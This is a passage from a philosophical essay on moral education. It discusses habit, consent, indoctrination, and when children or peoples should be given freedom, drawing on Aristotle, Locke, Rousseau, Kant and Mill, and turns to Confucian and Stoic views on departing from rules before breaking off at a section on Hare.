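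Vigani makes a good case that habits need not be mindless, and she concedes that parents could produce the same polite behaviour by coercion or conditioning, which would not help a child become virtuous. But a child who responds to a raised eyebrow is checking whether she has done what her father expects, without yet asking whether he is right to expect it. A boy raised among thieves could learn in the same way to notice mistakes in a burglary, such as leaving a window open behind him.

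Harðarson, drawing on Locke, goes a little further and recommends the habit of stopping to think before acting on a desire. This habit is useful whatever a person was brought up to believe, because it gives her time to question her other habits too. It does not guarantee that she will, and Harðarson accepts that some people may use the time only to work out what others will think of them.

Curren (2013), in *Motivational Dimensions of Moral Learning*, doubts that early training leads people to act "from habit" at all. A man who drives the same way to work every day acts from habit, but a young violinist with a good teacher does not. She and her teacher talk about what they hear, she learns to judge her own playing, and she comes to want qualities in it that she could not have imagined when she started. Curren agrees with Sherman and the philosopher Julia Annas that learning to be good is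 much more like learning the violin. Annas adds that the learner has to understand what in the teacher's performance to copy, because she will face situations that the teacher never did. The girl who learned honesty partly by copying her mother could copy her well only by working out whether her mother was trying to answer every question truthfully or to avoid deceiving people entitled to the truth.

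Curren's answer seems the best of these because it explains how training could lead the girl to wonder without a course in ethics. The psychological puzzle looks so hard mainly because Peters had a narrow idea of habit. But some parents do train their children as Peters described, by reward and punishment with no discussion, and for those children the puzzle may be as hard as he thought.

### Shaping a child who cannot consent

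Even if the girl's training taught her to think, nobody asked her whether she wanted it. In 1972 the philosopher Gerald Dworkin suggested that parents who restrict a child are betting that she will later see the wisdom of it. The girl's parents win that bet if, at thirty, she is glad they punished her lies.

Kristjánsson reports several difficulties with this. If she had a right at four not to be treated that way, it is puzzling how her gratitude twenty-six years later could cancel it. Her parents may also have trained her to be grateful. And she cannot later examine and approve some of what shaped her, such as a tone of voice or a look of disappointment.

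One alternative is to ignore consent and ask whether the upbringing helps the child become autonomous. But Kristjánsson thinks this leaves it unclear whether the process or the outcome justifies what the parents do. If only the outcome matters, they may manipulate her as much as they like, provided that she ends up autonomous. But parents can also follow the right process and still raise a woman who votes as they do without thinking about it, so it seems sensible to require both. Kristjánsson then wonders why her consent should not count as well, since giving consent is a standard way of exercising autonomy. Perhaps her approval as an adult should count as some evidence that her upbringing went well, even if it did not make the upbringing permissible.

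His own answer, on Aristotle's behalf, is that parents may shape a child because she needs practical wisdom to live a good life and can get it no other way. They also cannot avoid shaping her. Curren points out that children could not learn to speak or exchange reasons without being drawn into other people's ways of living. If the girl's parents had said nothing about lying, she would have picked up her views from her playmates. But parents with terrible ideas about the good life can use the same justification with just as much confidence.

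Critics complain that an Aristotelian education denies children autonomy because it gives them one idea of the good life before they can compare it with others. Cochran admits that this describes Aristotle accurately. But he replies that autonomy can mean having genuine access to other ideas of the good life, responding to reasons, or being able to justify what one sincerely believes. He argues that Aristotelian teaching strengthens autonomy in the last sense, because it makes people better at justifying their beliefs.

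That is a gain, but a person can become good at defending the only view she has ever met. If the girl can explain why honesty matters but has never heard anyone defend a lie, she is poorly placed to discover whether she is wrong. Cochran says the critics assume that how to live is an open question, while Aristotle thinks it has a single answer that people can know. Even if Aristotle is right, her parents may have the wrong answer, so he too has a reason to let her hear other answers.

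### Whose honesty is it?

Kristjánsson thinks Aristotle would reject the common modern view that the girl's moral opinions can be her own only if she breaks free from the parents and teachers who gave them to her. Aristotle holds that a child develops a sense of self through being valued by other people, so the girl had no earlier self whose views her parents could have replaced.

This is plausible, but it does not make everything her parents passed on to her truly her own. A girl who picked up her mother's terror of dogs might be glad to lose it. She may one day feel the same about honesty, and the question is whether she could then examine it fairly.

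Curren presents this as a dilemma. If a person's upbringing limits her ability to criticise the morality she learned, nobody who grew up with that morality has any rational assurance that it is sound. If it does not, her criticism may destroy the feelings that make her take morality seriously. She could become a free rider, who benefits from other people's honesty and lies when it suits her.

His solution is to make giving and accepting reasons one of the habits that children learn. They should then come to see themselves as both decent people and people who care about the truth. Someone like this will not want to make a selfish exception of herself, but she will be willing to consider objections. She can disagree with a teacher who cares about truth without being disloyal, because she honours him by caring about it too. Aristotle does this when he criticises a theory that his friends introduced,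 saying that piety requires us to put truth above our friends.

Suppose the girl's father asks her to tell a neighbour on the phone that he is out. She refuses, and quotes his own rule back to him. She learned the rule from him but is now using it against his wishes, which is good evidence that her honesty no longer depends on his approval. Annas thinks that people who take an ideal seriously may come to feel that they belong with others who share it, wherever they are, and may feel more distant from relatives who fall short of it. Curren finds this plausible, but notes that Annas does not support it with psychological research.

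### Training and indoctrination

Some parents would never let a daughter reason for herself. They might tell her that only wicked children question what their parents say. This looks like indoctrination, but philosophers disagree about what makes it so.

One way to tell whether training is indoctrination is to look at the teacher's method. Curren describes indoctrinating methods as manipulation that makes doubt and contrary evidence seem evil, weak or dangerous. By this test, parents who call questions wicked are clearly indoctrinating. But the test must not count every method except argument as indoctrination, because nobody can argue a two-year-old into honesty.

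John White, another philosopher of education, looks instead at the teacher's intention. In 1967 he said that indoctrinators try to implant a belief so that nothing will shake it, and more recently that they try to prevent reflection on it. Hand (2018) replies in *Moral education and indoctrination* that preventing people from thinking for themselves is just as bad when nobody intends it. This seems right, since parents who merely repeat what their own parents told them may close a child's mind without meaning to.

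Hand therefore judges teaching by its outcome. Teaching is indoctrination if it leaves people holding beliefs on some basis other than evidence and argument. Such beliefs are hard to correct because new evidence has little effect on them. This test fits what worries most of us about indoctrination, but it is difficult to apply to small children. At four the girl may think lying is wrong only because her parents say so, and it would be silly to accuse them of indoctrinating her already. The test has to be applied to the result of her whole upbringing, which may not be clear for years.

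A test of content is whether the teacher could support the belief with good enough reasons. Hand thinks content matters because, if the evidence for a belief is inconclusive, a teacher cannot reliably pass it on by reasoning alone and has to add some kind of pressure. But content cannot be the only test, because a teacher can also bully a child into a belief for which there are excellent reasons.

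### Hand's proposal

These points lead Hand to a proposal about what schools should teach. In *Moral education in the community of inquiry*, he divides moral standards into three groups:

| Group | His examples | What the teacher should do |
|---|---|---|
| Justified: there is decisive reason to accept them | Do not cheat; keep your promises | Persuade pupils, by argument, to accept them |
| Controversial: the arguments are inconclusive | Do not eat meat; vote in elections | Explain both sides and let pupils decide |
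| Unjustified: there is decisive reason to reject them | Do not engage in homosexual acts | Show pupils what is wrong with the arguments for them |

Hand counts the rule against lying as justified. He argues that people are roughly equal in strength and cleverness, care more about themselves and their families than about strangers, and do not have enough of everything to go round. Left to themselves, they tend to fight and to stop cooperating. Basic rules against killing, stealing and lying make this less likely, as long as people are committed to them and expect the same of everyone else.

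Adults should also train children to feel and act accordingly, but Hand thinks this is defensible only if it comes with disciplined inquiry into the reasons. The girl's parents may therefore praise her for owning up, as long as someone also helps her find out why honesty is worthwhile.

White imagines a pupil who accepts all this and still steals sweets, since one theft will not bring down society. Hand answers that the argument is a reason for being committed to the rule, and that the pupil should consider it when she is calm. In the shop, her habits and sense of shame should stop her. She might give up the commitment and only pretend to have it. But she would have to keep pretending to everyone she knows, and most people care at least somewhat about those they would harm. These reasons should persuade most pupils to keep the commitment, though perhaps not a good liar who cares about nobody.

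The girl has an evening to think, so she has time to consider Hand's argument. It gives her a strong reason to remain an honest person, but it does not settle what she should say to the boys. Hand's justified standards also include not causing harm and helping people in need, which here seem to conflict with not lying. A teacher could teach that lying is wrong, leave open whether the girl may lie to protect her friend, and still be following Hand's proposal.

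### Who decides what is settled?

Someone has to sort the standards into Hand's groups, and critics doubt that anyone can do it reliably. Sprod (2020) argues that the sharp divisions between the groups do not stand up to scrutiny. Another reply, *Against directive teaching in the moral Community of Inquiry*, accepts that teachers can pass on moral beliefs without indoctrinating anyone, but warns that they may mistake a controversial standard for a settled one. Hand expects teachers to have a secure understanding of the standards and the arguments for them, but the reply draws on experience in schools to argue that this is unrealistic.

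Hand's own examples show how serious the mistake can be. He puts the ban on homosexual acts among the standards that teachers should argue against. A century ago, many teachers would have put it among the justified ones, just as confidently. Hand can rightly say that those teachers never had decisive reasons for the ban, but they believed that they had.

*Moving beyond rationalistic responses to the concern about indoctrination in moral education* argues that Hand's justification of the basic standards fails by its own standards, and that a teacher who relies on it could indoctrinate pupils by accident. If the justification does fail, a teacher who presents it as decisive is pressuring pupils without realising it.

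A teacher who leaves every moral question open is still deciding which standards are settled, because she has decided that none are. As Hand says, she deceives her pupils if she presents the arguments for and against cheating as evenly balanced. So the fact that teachers can misjudge which standards are settled is no reason to stop them from teaching any standards directly.

When a teacher is unsure whether a standard is settled or controversial, it is safer to treat it as controversial, because wrongly treating it as settled is the worse mistake. If she treats the rule against cheating as open, most pupils will probably still have decent habits from home, but if she treats a doubtful rule as settled, they may believe it for life. She can reduce this risk by giving her actual reasons, since pupils can find the flaw in a bad argument, while a disapproving look gives them little to examine.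 If the girl asks whether to lie to the boys and the teacher does not know, the teacher should say so and go through the arguments with her.

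## Must people be given freedom before they are fit for it?

Plato wants adults to set a child free only after making him fit to govern himself. Several modern philosophers doubted that fitness can always come first, because people seem to learn to judge partly by judging. Suppose a ten-year-old boy has promised to feed a neighbour's rabbits, but his friends invite him to the river. His parents could order him to keep the promise, explain why he should, or leave the decision to him. If they always order him, the rabbits will be fed, but it is not obvious how he will learn to weigh a promise against something he badly wants to do.

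### Locke on reason and release

The English philosopher John Locke (1632–1704) applied Plato's order to freedom as a whole. In the sixth chapter of his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he says that children are not born in full equality with adults, though they are born to it. He compares their parents' authority to the swaddling clothes that support a weak infant, and says that age and reason loosen it until it drops off. Parents have this authority only because they have a duty to care for children who cannot yet guide themselves, so it ends when the children can. A grown son still owes his parents honour, but he no longer has to obey them.

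Locke thinks a free person governs himself within a law, which requires enough reason to understand the law. Freeing a child before he has that reason would abandon him to a life as wretched as an animal's. But Locke sets the standard low. The same degree of understanding that made the father free makes the son free, so a father cannot demand wisdom he does not have himself.

Reason takes practice as well as age. Harðarson quotes Locke's remark that we are born to be rational creatures, but "Use and Exercise only" make us so. Locke recommends mathematics to make people reasonable, not to make them mathematicians. In *Some Thoughts Concerning Education* (1693), he also asks for early obedience, because a child who never submits to other people's reason is unlikely to submit to his own later.

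Yet Locke wants parents to reason with children almost as soon as they can talk. A parent should give short reasons that the child can follow, since long arguments only confuse children, and should give them calmly enough to show that the order is not a whim. As a son grows, his father should ask his advice about things he knows something about. Locke says that the sooner a father treats his son as a man, the sooner the son will begin to be one. So although full freedom has to wait for reason, Locke thinks parents can treat a child in some ways as a reasonable person before he is one.

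Harðarson reports that some readers find *Some Thoughts* authoritarian because Locke gives so much advice on shaping a child's desires. He answers with Locke's example of a drunkard who sees his health and money going but still goes to the tavern at the usual hour. Nobody is stopping the drunkard from doing as he wants, but he cannot make himself want what he judges best, and Locke thinks people need training to do that. This is a fair defence of early training, though it does not show that a child must also obey in matters where he could safely do as he likes.

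### Rousseau's objection

In *Emile* (1762), which describes how a tutor raises an imaginary boy, Jean-Jacques Rousseau attacks what he calls Locke's great maxim, that adults should reason with children. He says he has met nothing sillier than children who have been reasoned with a great deal. He argues that reason develops last, out of the other faculties, so a tutor who educates a child by reasoning with him relies on the ability that the education is meant to produce.

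Rousseau imagines such a lesson, in which a tutor tells a child not to do something because it is wrong. When the child asks what "wrong" means, the tutor can only say that people punish it. The child says he will do it in secret and lie if anyone asks. The tutor tells him he must not lie, the child asks why, and the same exchange begins again. Children taught this way learn to talk back and to think themselves as wise as their masters. Plato feared that young men would treat argument as a sport, and Rousseau thinks small children can pick up the same habit from their tutors.

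*Kant on Enlightened Moral Pedagogy* (Merritt, 2011) quotes Rousseau as saying that a tutor "ought to give no precepts at all" but should lead the child to discover them. Emile, for example, plants beans and proudly waters them, but the gardener digs them up because Emile has ruined the melons the gardener had already sown there. Emile learns what property is by losing his beans and hearing the gardener's complaint. Rousseau would not have let our boy promise to feed the rabbits, since he thinks young children cannot see far enough ahead for their promises to count.

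Rousseau's objection works against reasons that a child cannot understand. But the tutor in his dialogue reasons badly, and a better one could have given a reason the child would understand. "The rabbits will be hungry" is not circular, and most ten-year-olds can see why it matters. Locke had already warned against using long arguments with children, so he and Rousseau disagree less than Rousseau suggests.

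Emile's freedom is also partly staged. Rousseau says that subjection is most complete when it keeps the appearance of freedom, and that the pupil should do only what he wants but want only what his tutor wants him to do. Emile practises drawing conclusions from what happens to him, but unlike a boy whose parents openly give him orders, he cannot object to being controlled because he does not know that he is.

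### Kant on freedom under restraint

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) shared Rousseau's dislike of mechanical teaching but wanted children to know that adults were restraining them. In *On Education* (1803), he says that one of the greatest problems of education is how to combine necessary restraint with the child's ability to use his own free will.

He thinks restraint is necessary because human beings have no instinct to guide them and love freedom so much that, once used to it, they will sacrifice everything else for it. He says people can make up for poor schooling later in life, but not for a lack of early discipline. Princes often turn out badly, in his view, because nobody opposed them when they were young, just as a tree standing alone in a field grows crooked while one in a forest grows straight. But if children get only restraint, they will never be able to use their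 freedom properly when their education ends.

Kant therefore wants to leave a child free in everything from the beginning, except where he might hurt himself, as when he grabs at a knife, or interfere with other people's freedom, as when he screams. The child should also learn that he can get what he wants only by letting others get what they want. For example, if he refuses to learn his lessons, he misses a treat. Adults should also show him that they restrain him so that he can one day manage without them, although Kant admits that this is the last thing a child comes to understand.

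On this view, parents must justify each restraint they place on a child, who does not have to earn freedom first. Kant suggests some modest ways for the child to practise using freedom. He may choose for himself in unimportant matters, as long as he sticks to any rule he makes. He should also have some pocket money of his own to help people in need, because giving away only his parents' money does not show that he is compassionate.

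In Kant's account, a child at first obeys because he cannot judge for himself. Later he thinks for himself within certain rules. Education ends at about sixteen, when nature has made him able to guide his own conduct and have children, though adults may still exercise some discipline secretly.

Kant wants the child to learn to act on maxims, which are rules that a person adopts for himself, and to see that they are reasonable. Rewards and punishments do not achieve this. If parents pay a boy to feed the rabbits, he will go to the river instead as soon as he wants that more than the money. And when he grows up and finds that people do not always reward goodness, he will do right or wrong according to which benefits him more.

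It is less clear when a child should hear the reasons. Kant says that children must not argue about everything, but that they should understand the principles when a question of duty comes up, and that teachers should draw these ideas out of them by questioning, as Socrates did. Yet he also says that it is useless to talk to children about duty, because they think of it as something they are beaten for neglecting. The notes may never have been consistent. *Kant and Education* (Rhys Davids, 1900) explains that Kant did not prepare them for publication himself, but gave loose leaves to a former pupil, Theodor Rink, who made a selection. Perhaps Kant meant that explanations of duty should begin late in childhood, since he lets a boy of ten judge a hard moral case in a book he did write for publication.

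### Three maxims of thinking

Merritt argues that it is a mistake to read Kant's call to think for oneself as advice to ignore everyone else, because Kant usually gives three maxims together: to think for oneself, to think in the position of everyone else, and always to think consistently with oneself.

None of them is enough by itself. A girl who only thinks for herself may mistake her own habits and wishes for facts about what is right, and Kant says that comparing our thoughts with other people's is our best way to correct them. If she only adopts other people's points of view, she will have no thoughts of her own. If she cares only about consistency, she may end up with a consistent set of superstitions.

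Merritt notes that, for Kant, people achieve consistency only after much practice with the other two maxims. She takes him to mean that an immature thinker feels torn between having her own opinion and agreeing with others, and that the conflict fades as she gets used to judging in their company. The thinker may keep most of what her parents taught her, provided she has tested it on various cases and seen for herself that it applies. On this reading, people learn to think independently by practising it with others.

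### The boy of ten and the honest man

In *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant describes a way to give the young this practice in moral matters. He accepts that an uncultivated mind first needs appeals to its own advantage or fear, which he calls "leading-strings", after the straps used to hold up a child learning to walk. Once these appeals have had some effect, he says, the teacher should turn to the moral motive itself.

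Kant observes that people who find every other subtle discussion tedious will happily argue about whether someone's good deed was really good. He cannot understand why teachers have not made use of this. He thinks they should first teach a list of duties, then search biographies for examples and let pupils compete in judging them. The pupils ask whether an action was right, and then whether the person did it because it was right. He advises against stories of spectacular nobility, because children who dream of heroic deeds may come to look down on everyday obligations.

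Kant imagines telling a boy of about ten the story of an honest man. Some people want the man to join them in slandering an innocent and powerless person, such as Anne Boleyn when Henry VIII accused her. They offer him gifts and high rank, he refuses, and the boy approves. Then the man's friends desert him, relatives threaten to disinherit him, and his prince threatens him with prison and death. His family, facing extreme poverty, begs him to give in. He feels their suffering and wishes he had never lived to see the day, but he does not waver. Kant thinks the boy will pass from approval to admiration, then to amazement, and finally to veneration and a lively wish to be such a man himself, "though certainly not in such circumstances".

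Kant worries that because pupils enjoy using their minds well in the judging game, they may come to admire virtue as they would something beautiful, without trying to acquire it. He proposes using examples like the honest man to draw pupils' attention to their own inner freedom to resist their desires.

Merritt doubts that this remedy is enough. The boy ends with a wish, and for Kant, people merely wish for something, rather than choose it, when they are not aware that they can bring it about. So the boy may remain a spectator who would love to be brave but has no idea that he could be.

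Merritt's solution depends on how the story builds. When the man turns down the gifts, the boy approves and silently assumes that he would do the same. As the threats get worse, the boy becomes less sure. If he means to think consistently, he cannot approve of the man's principle and exempt himself from it. Merritt says that the boy feels this as humiliation, and that he can either find fault with the honest man, which gets rid of the uncomfortable comparison, or accept the comparison and try to live up to the man's example.

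This explains well how judging someone else could lead a boy to judge himself. But Merritt also says that the final step "is not left to chance", because the training has sharpened the boy's sense of what moral knowledge demands. That claim is too strong, given her own point that nobody can make another person adopt an aim. A clever boy could consistently decide that refusing bribes is admirable and that ruining one's family is not. He might have a point, since the man's family are suffering for a decision they did not make.

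There is also no evidence that the method works. Kant admits that nobody has tried it, and he claims only that people are receptive to the moral motive. Besides, a boy can judge a hundred stories without giving anything up. Kant comes nearer to real practice with an example that a ten-year-old has plenty of chances to follow: someone who alone knows that he has wronged a man he dislikes manages to confess and make amends.

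In *Moral Literacy*, Herman (1997) takes a broadly Kantian approach to the gap between knowing duties and acting on them, comparing moral competence to literacy. Someone who can name and date the great operas but cannot hear the difference between Mozart and Verdi is not musically literate. Similarly, someone who can recite a list of duties is not morally literate unless she can use what she knows in judging and acting, and can go on to learn more.

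The comparison with literacy is useful here because people pick up books before they can read, and literacy comes in degrees. Herman also says that everyone reaches adulthood with faults from their upbringing and with values that may not suit the tasks ahead. Nobody would ever be fit for freedom if fitness meant having no such faults.

### Nobody ripens in captivity

Kant's most direct attack on the rule of "first fit, then free" is in a footnote in *Religion within the Limits of Bare Reason* (1793). He says he cannot accept the claim, made even by clever men, that a people struggling for civil freedom is not yet ripe for it, that a landowner's bondmen are not yet ripe for freedom, or that mankind is not yet ripe for freedom of belief.

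Kant says that if people must be fit for freedom before they are given it, freedom will never come, since we cannot ripen for it "if we are not first of all placed therein". People's reason matures only through their own efforts, and they can make those efforts only when they are free. He grants that their first attempts will be crude, and usually more painful and dangerous than life under someone else's orders and care. He does not object if rulers, forced by circumstances, put off freedom for a very long time, but he does object to their treating it as a principle that the people under them are unfit for freedom, which is convenient for the rulers but not obviously just.

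Kant had already made a similar point about public debate in *A response to the question What is Enlightenment* (1784). He says that a public needs only the freedom to use reason publicly in order to enlighten itself, though it will do so slowly. People use their reason publicly when they address the reading public as scholars. They use it privately when they carry out the duties of an official post, and there the state may restrict them quite narrowly. An official may therefore criticise an order in print but must still carry it out. This makes it much safer to give freedom to people who are not yet ready for it, because most of their early mistakes will be in what they write.

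Kant's footnote is about adults, and he never mentions children in it. When he says it is convenient to rule this way in "state, household, and church", he seems to mean the household of a landowner with his bondmen. It would be odd for him to mean that parents should release infants at once, since he also thought early discipline was indispensable.

The argument would not support that conclusion anyway. Bondmen are adults who already run farms and raise families, and the law holds them back, not any lack of reason. A two-year-old will understand far more at six however little freedom he gets, partly because he is growing and learning to talk. A child may also not survive his first crude attempts at using freedom. He does need practice to learn to use it, but that is no reason to start where mistakes are most dangerous.

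But one part of the argument applies to children. If reason matures through a person's own efforts, parents who never let a child decide anything are preventing the fitness they say they are waiting for. They may also never find out that they are wrong. Suppose the boy's parents take him next door every morning because they think he would forget the rabbits. He feeds them every time, but his parents never learn whether he would have remembered. The man of weak reason whom Plato puts under a master is in the same position as the boy.

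The argument therefore supports giving a child some freedom before anyone is sure he can use it, but it does not establish how much. Kant's advice about knives and pocket money suggests that the amount should depend on what the child could damage.

### Mill on practice, and on whole peoples

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill (1806–1873) argues that society may force an adult to do something only to prevent harm to others. A central reason, given in the third chapter, is that people exercise judgement, and even moral preference, only when they make a choice. Someone who does a thing because it is the custom makes no choice, and so gets no practice in seeing or wanting what is best. Mill holds that mental and moral powers, like muscles, improve only with use.

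Mill thinks it would be absurd to live as if nobody had discovered anything before we were born, but that people whose faculties are mature may use and interpret what they learned when young in their own way. Suppose a woman's parents taught her never to lend money to relatives. They may have generalised from one dishonest uncle, or the rule may suit most families but not hers. Even if it does suit hers, Mill thinks that following it merely because it is the custom does nothing to develop her judgement.

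Mill goes too far when he says "only", because people also learn by watching others choose and by taking good advice. Practice can also make a person worse, as when someone repeats a bad tennis stroke every day until it becomes a habit. Mill partly admits this in his second chapter, where he says that people correct their mistakes by discussion as well as experience, because they need discussion to interpret their experience. Kant's second maxim serves the same purpose.

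In his first chapter, Mill excludes children and young people below the legal age of adulthood from his principle because they still need protection from their own actions. He later says that society has the whole of their childhood in which to make them capable of rational conduct. But if judgement grows only by use, they need to use it during those years, or they will come of age without practice. Mill's father seems to have understood this, though he was a formidably strict teacher. Mill recalls in his *Autobiography* that his father never told him anything he could find out by thinking until he had tried his hardest to find it out.

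Mill also excludes some whole societies. He calls them backward, compares them to people who have not come of age, and says that despotism is a legitimate way to govern "barbarians", provided that it aims to improve them and does so. He thinks that until a people can improve through free and equal discussion, the best it can hope for is to obey a ruler as good as Akbar or Charlemagne. Mill had worked for thirty-five years for the East India Company, which governed much of India.

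This is hard to reconcile with Mill's third chapter. If people develop judgement by choosing, a people that simply obeys will not develop much of it. Mill could say that a good despot would let his subjects practise making decisions in local affairs, but then they would no longer merely be obeying.

The exclusion also shows how easily people in power can abuse a test of maturity. The British decided whether Indians were ready to govern themselves, and they stood to lose an empire if the answer was yes. Mill's condition that despotism must actually improve people gives little protection if the despot measures the improvement. The British also judged millions of people at once, including many who were better educated than the clerks who governed them.

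Kant objected to calling people unripe for freedom, but he too made that mistake. He said in his lectures that "savage nations" can never get used to European manners, and he described the people of Tahiti as remaining children all their lives.

Parents can abuse the test in similar ways, for example by judging a daughter immature because they need her help at home. But they were once children themselves, they usually love the child, and their authority normally ends within a known number of years. A colony has none of these protections, so a rule that is tolerable in a family can be terrible there.

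### Is practice the reward of maturity or its cause?

Plato treats practice in moral argument mainly as a reward for maturity, whereas Kant and Mill think practice in judging helps produce maturity. Locke thinks the same of practice in reasoning, though he would delay full freedom. Rousseau delays moral argument much as Plato does, but he has Emile learn from his own mistakes in the garden long before then.

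Even in Callipolis, Plato has to allow some freedom before proof of fitness, contrary to his usual order. His future rulers gain experience by holding office, and his tests cannot show whether a youth will stand his ground unless he has a chance to run.

The two sides also have different kinds of practice in mind. Plato's young men practise refuting people and learn only who won. They could do this for years without becoming better judges of anything. A boy who decides whether to go to the river finds out by evening whether the rabbits are hungry and the neighbour is angry. Plato has a good case for delaying practice in refutation, at least for people who only want to win, but his case gives parents little reason to delay practice in making decisions like the boy's. The boy's parents can let him choose, feed the rabbits themselves if he forgets, and leave him to explain himself to the neighbour.

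## When may a person depart from the rules they were taught?

Even someone with plenty of practice in moral judgement acts from training for most of the day. A grown woman hands back extra change, turns up when she said she would and keeps a friend's secret without deliberating. But following a rule is sometimes wrong, as with the borrowed weapon, so she needs to know when to stop and think. The early Confucians, the Roman philosopher Seneca and the English philosopher R. M. Hare all worked on this problem, but they disagreed about what she should do once she has stopped.

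### Weighing comes last

The *Analects* is a collection of sayings that followers of Confucius (551–479 BCE) compiled over several centuries. In one saying, Confucius lists four things people may do together: study, pursue the Way (the right pattern of human life), take a stand, and share in *quan*. He says that a man may be fit for one of these but not yet for the next. *Quan* means weighing, and here it refers to weighing circumstances to decide whether to make an exception. Eno (2015), in *The Analects of Confucius*, where the passage is 9.30 (9.29 in some editions), explains that only a true *junzi*, or morally exemplary person, has the authority to break the rules.

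In passage 2.4 Confucius describes a similar progress in his own life. He set his heart on learning at fifteen and took his stand at thirty, but he could not follow his heart's desires without overstepping the bounds until he was seventy. Eno thinks this passage is probably a later addition. It describes one remarkable man and does not set a minimum age for making exceptions, but it puts forty years between standing firm and being able to trust one's desires.

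Confucius departs from some rules of ritual and keeps others. Ritual called for a hemp cap, but he wears silk like everyone else because it is cheaper. It also called for bowing to the ruler at the foot of the steps, and he still does so although other people now bow at the top. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Ethics* explains that a cheaper cap leaves the spirit of the ceremony unchanged, whereas climbing the steps first takes the ruler's permission for granted. Recognizing this difference requires knowing what the bow expresses, which people mostly learn by bowing. A young man who had never taken the ceremony seriously would miss the difference and drop both customs as inconvenient.

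This is one reason why discretion comes after firmness. *A Developmental Approach to Virtue and Virtue Ethics* (Liu, 2026) gives a more general reason, that practising virtue has to change learners before they can grasp what virtue is. For example, a stingy man cannot fully understand generosity because he does not know the joy of giving, so he is badly placed to judge when generosity requires him to ignore his family's rule about what to spend on a wedding present. Liu may overstate the point, since even a stingy man can see that a starving beggar needs bread. But the stingy man will probably find more reasons to spend less than the rule says than to spend more.

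### The drowning sister-in-law

The best-known Confucian exception comes from Mencius, who lived in the fourth century BCE. *Moral Beauty and the Beast* (van Els, 2021) translates the exchange (*Mencius* 4A17), in which a courtier, Chunyu Kun, asks whether ritual forbids men and women to touch when they hand things to each other. Mencius says it does. Chunyu Kun asks whether he would give his hand to his drowning sister-in-law. Mencius replies that only a beast would not, and that rescuing her is a matter of *quan*.

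Mencius does not conclude that the rule against touching is bad. The encyclopedia article *Chinese Philosophy* reports Antonio Cua's view that people learn from ritual rules what is respectful in standard situations, and use the virtue of *yi*, or rightness, to judge when an emergency requires them to set a rule aside. The rescuer's training still governs how he makes the exception. A contributor to *Is it Possible to be Too Yi 義?*, an online discussion, says that he breaks the ritual code by taking the woman's hand but may still act with propriety, since he does not, for example, strip naked for no reason.

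The case does not fit easily with passage 9.30. If weighing is the last and hardest thing a person learns, an ordinary man on the bank should not attempt it, yet Mencius calls him a beast if he doesn't. The two are compatible if some exceptions are so obvious that any decent person can make them, and the high standard applies only to doubtful ones.

Mencius also defends a more doubtful exception. The legendary king Shun, famous for his devotion to his parents, married without telling them because he knew they would forbid it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mencius thinks that asking and being refused would have made Shun bitter towards them, so his silence protected the relationship that a son's duties are meant to serve. This may be true of Shun, but any young man whose parents dislike his girlfriend could make the same argument, and most are less devoted to their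 parents than Shun was.

### Does discretion excuse anything?

Confucius knew how easily people find reasons for what they want. Two of his disciples worked for the Ji family, which was planning to attack a tiny neighbouring territory. One of them, Ran Qiu, first said the attack was their master's idea and not theirs. He then said the territory would cause trouble for the family's descendants unless the family took it now. Confucius answered that the *junzi* detests people who make excuses to cover up their desires.

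Yet Confucius defends Guan Zhong, whose conduct could look just as bad. The duke of Qi killed his own brother, a prince whom Guan Zhong and another man served. The other man killed himself out of loyalty, while Guan Zhong became the duke's prime minister. Confucius points out that Guan Zhong brought the feudal lords together without war and that people still benefit from the order he created. He asks whether Guan Zhong should have shown the faithfulness of a common man or woman and cut his throat in a ditch. But these benefits took years to appear, and when Guan Zhong changed sides, nobody, perhaps not even he himself, could have told his decision from cowardice or ambition.

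Mencius sets some limits. After the drowning case, Chunyu Kun says that the whole world is drowning and asks why Mencius does not rescue it. Mencius replies that one rescues the world with the Way, not with one's hand. Van Els takes him to mean that a person may break a single rule in an emergency, but may never compromise morality as a whole or the integrity of someone who embodies it. Elsewhere Mencius says that the sages would not have killed one innocent person even to gain the world, which rules out much of what rulers usually excuse as necessary.

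However, integrity can also be an excuse. During a famine in the state of Qi, people hoped that Mencius would ask the king again to open the granaries. Mencius said this would be acting like Feng Fu. Feng Fu had been a tiger-catcher before he became a gentleman, and other gentlemen laughed at him when he went back to fighting a tiger. Van Els thinks Mencius probably refused because he would lose his standing if he repeated advice the king had not properly followed, and with it his chance to help more people later. The text does not say that he refused. If he did, a starving farmer might reasonably have wanted him to ask anyway, even if it made him look undignified.

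The limits help, but the Confucian account relies mainly on the character of the person making the exception, and people often judge their own character poorly. Those most confident that they have reached the last stage may be the most worrying.

### Seneca on precepts and principles

In *On the Value of Advice*, the ninety-fourth of his letters to his friend Lucilius, Seneca (about 4 BCE–65 CE) discusses precepts, or advice for people in particular roles, such as how a husband should treat his wife. Some people thought precepts were the only useful part of philosophy, but Aristo, an earlier Stoic, thought they were nearly useless. He said that someone who has learned to throw a javelin can hit any target he likes, and in the same way someone who has learned how to live does not need separate advice about wives and sons. He also said that precepts will not help a person with false beliefs,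 just as telling a man with cataracts how to walk will not help him until someone has treated his eyes.

Seneca replies that people often know things without paying attention to them. A man may know that it is wrong to chase other men's wives while demanding faithfulness from his own, and still do it. A blunt reminder might help him, but he does not need a new theory of marriage.

Precepts are not enough by themselves. In Letter 95, *On the Usefulness of Basic Principles*, Seneca notes that even arts like medicine have doctrines as well as advice. He compares precepts without principles to leaves that wither without a branch. One of his examples is a man who sits with a sick friend. We approve of this, but if the man is hoping for an inheritance, Seneca calls him a vulture waiting for a corpse. He follows the precept to visit the sick whichever motive he has.

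Seneca's principle for dealing with other people is that we are all parts of one great body. Someone who understands this can work out that he should help the shipwrecked, show a lost traveller the way and share his bread with the hungry, along with many other duties that nobody has listed for him. The principle should also help him notice when one of these rules does not hold. But it is so general that two people who accept it could still disagree about whether to tell a dying man the truth.

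Letter 33 in *Seneca's Moral Epistles 1-65* is about people who never get beyond precepts. When Lucilius asks for some quotable Stoic sayings, Seneca replies that memorising them is fine for boys, who cannot take in much more, but shameful for a grown man, who should have something of his own to say besides what Zeno, the school's founder, said. He distinguishes remembering a thing, which only keeps it safe, from knowing it, which means making it one's own. Seneca regards earlier thinkers as guides, not masters, and will take the old road unless he finds a shorter and smoother one.

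This fits his defence of reminders, because a reminder is useful to someone who already understands what it is about. A man who can only repeat his teachers may not even notice when he meets a case they never discussed.

### Hare's two levels

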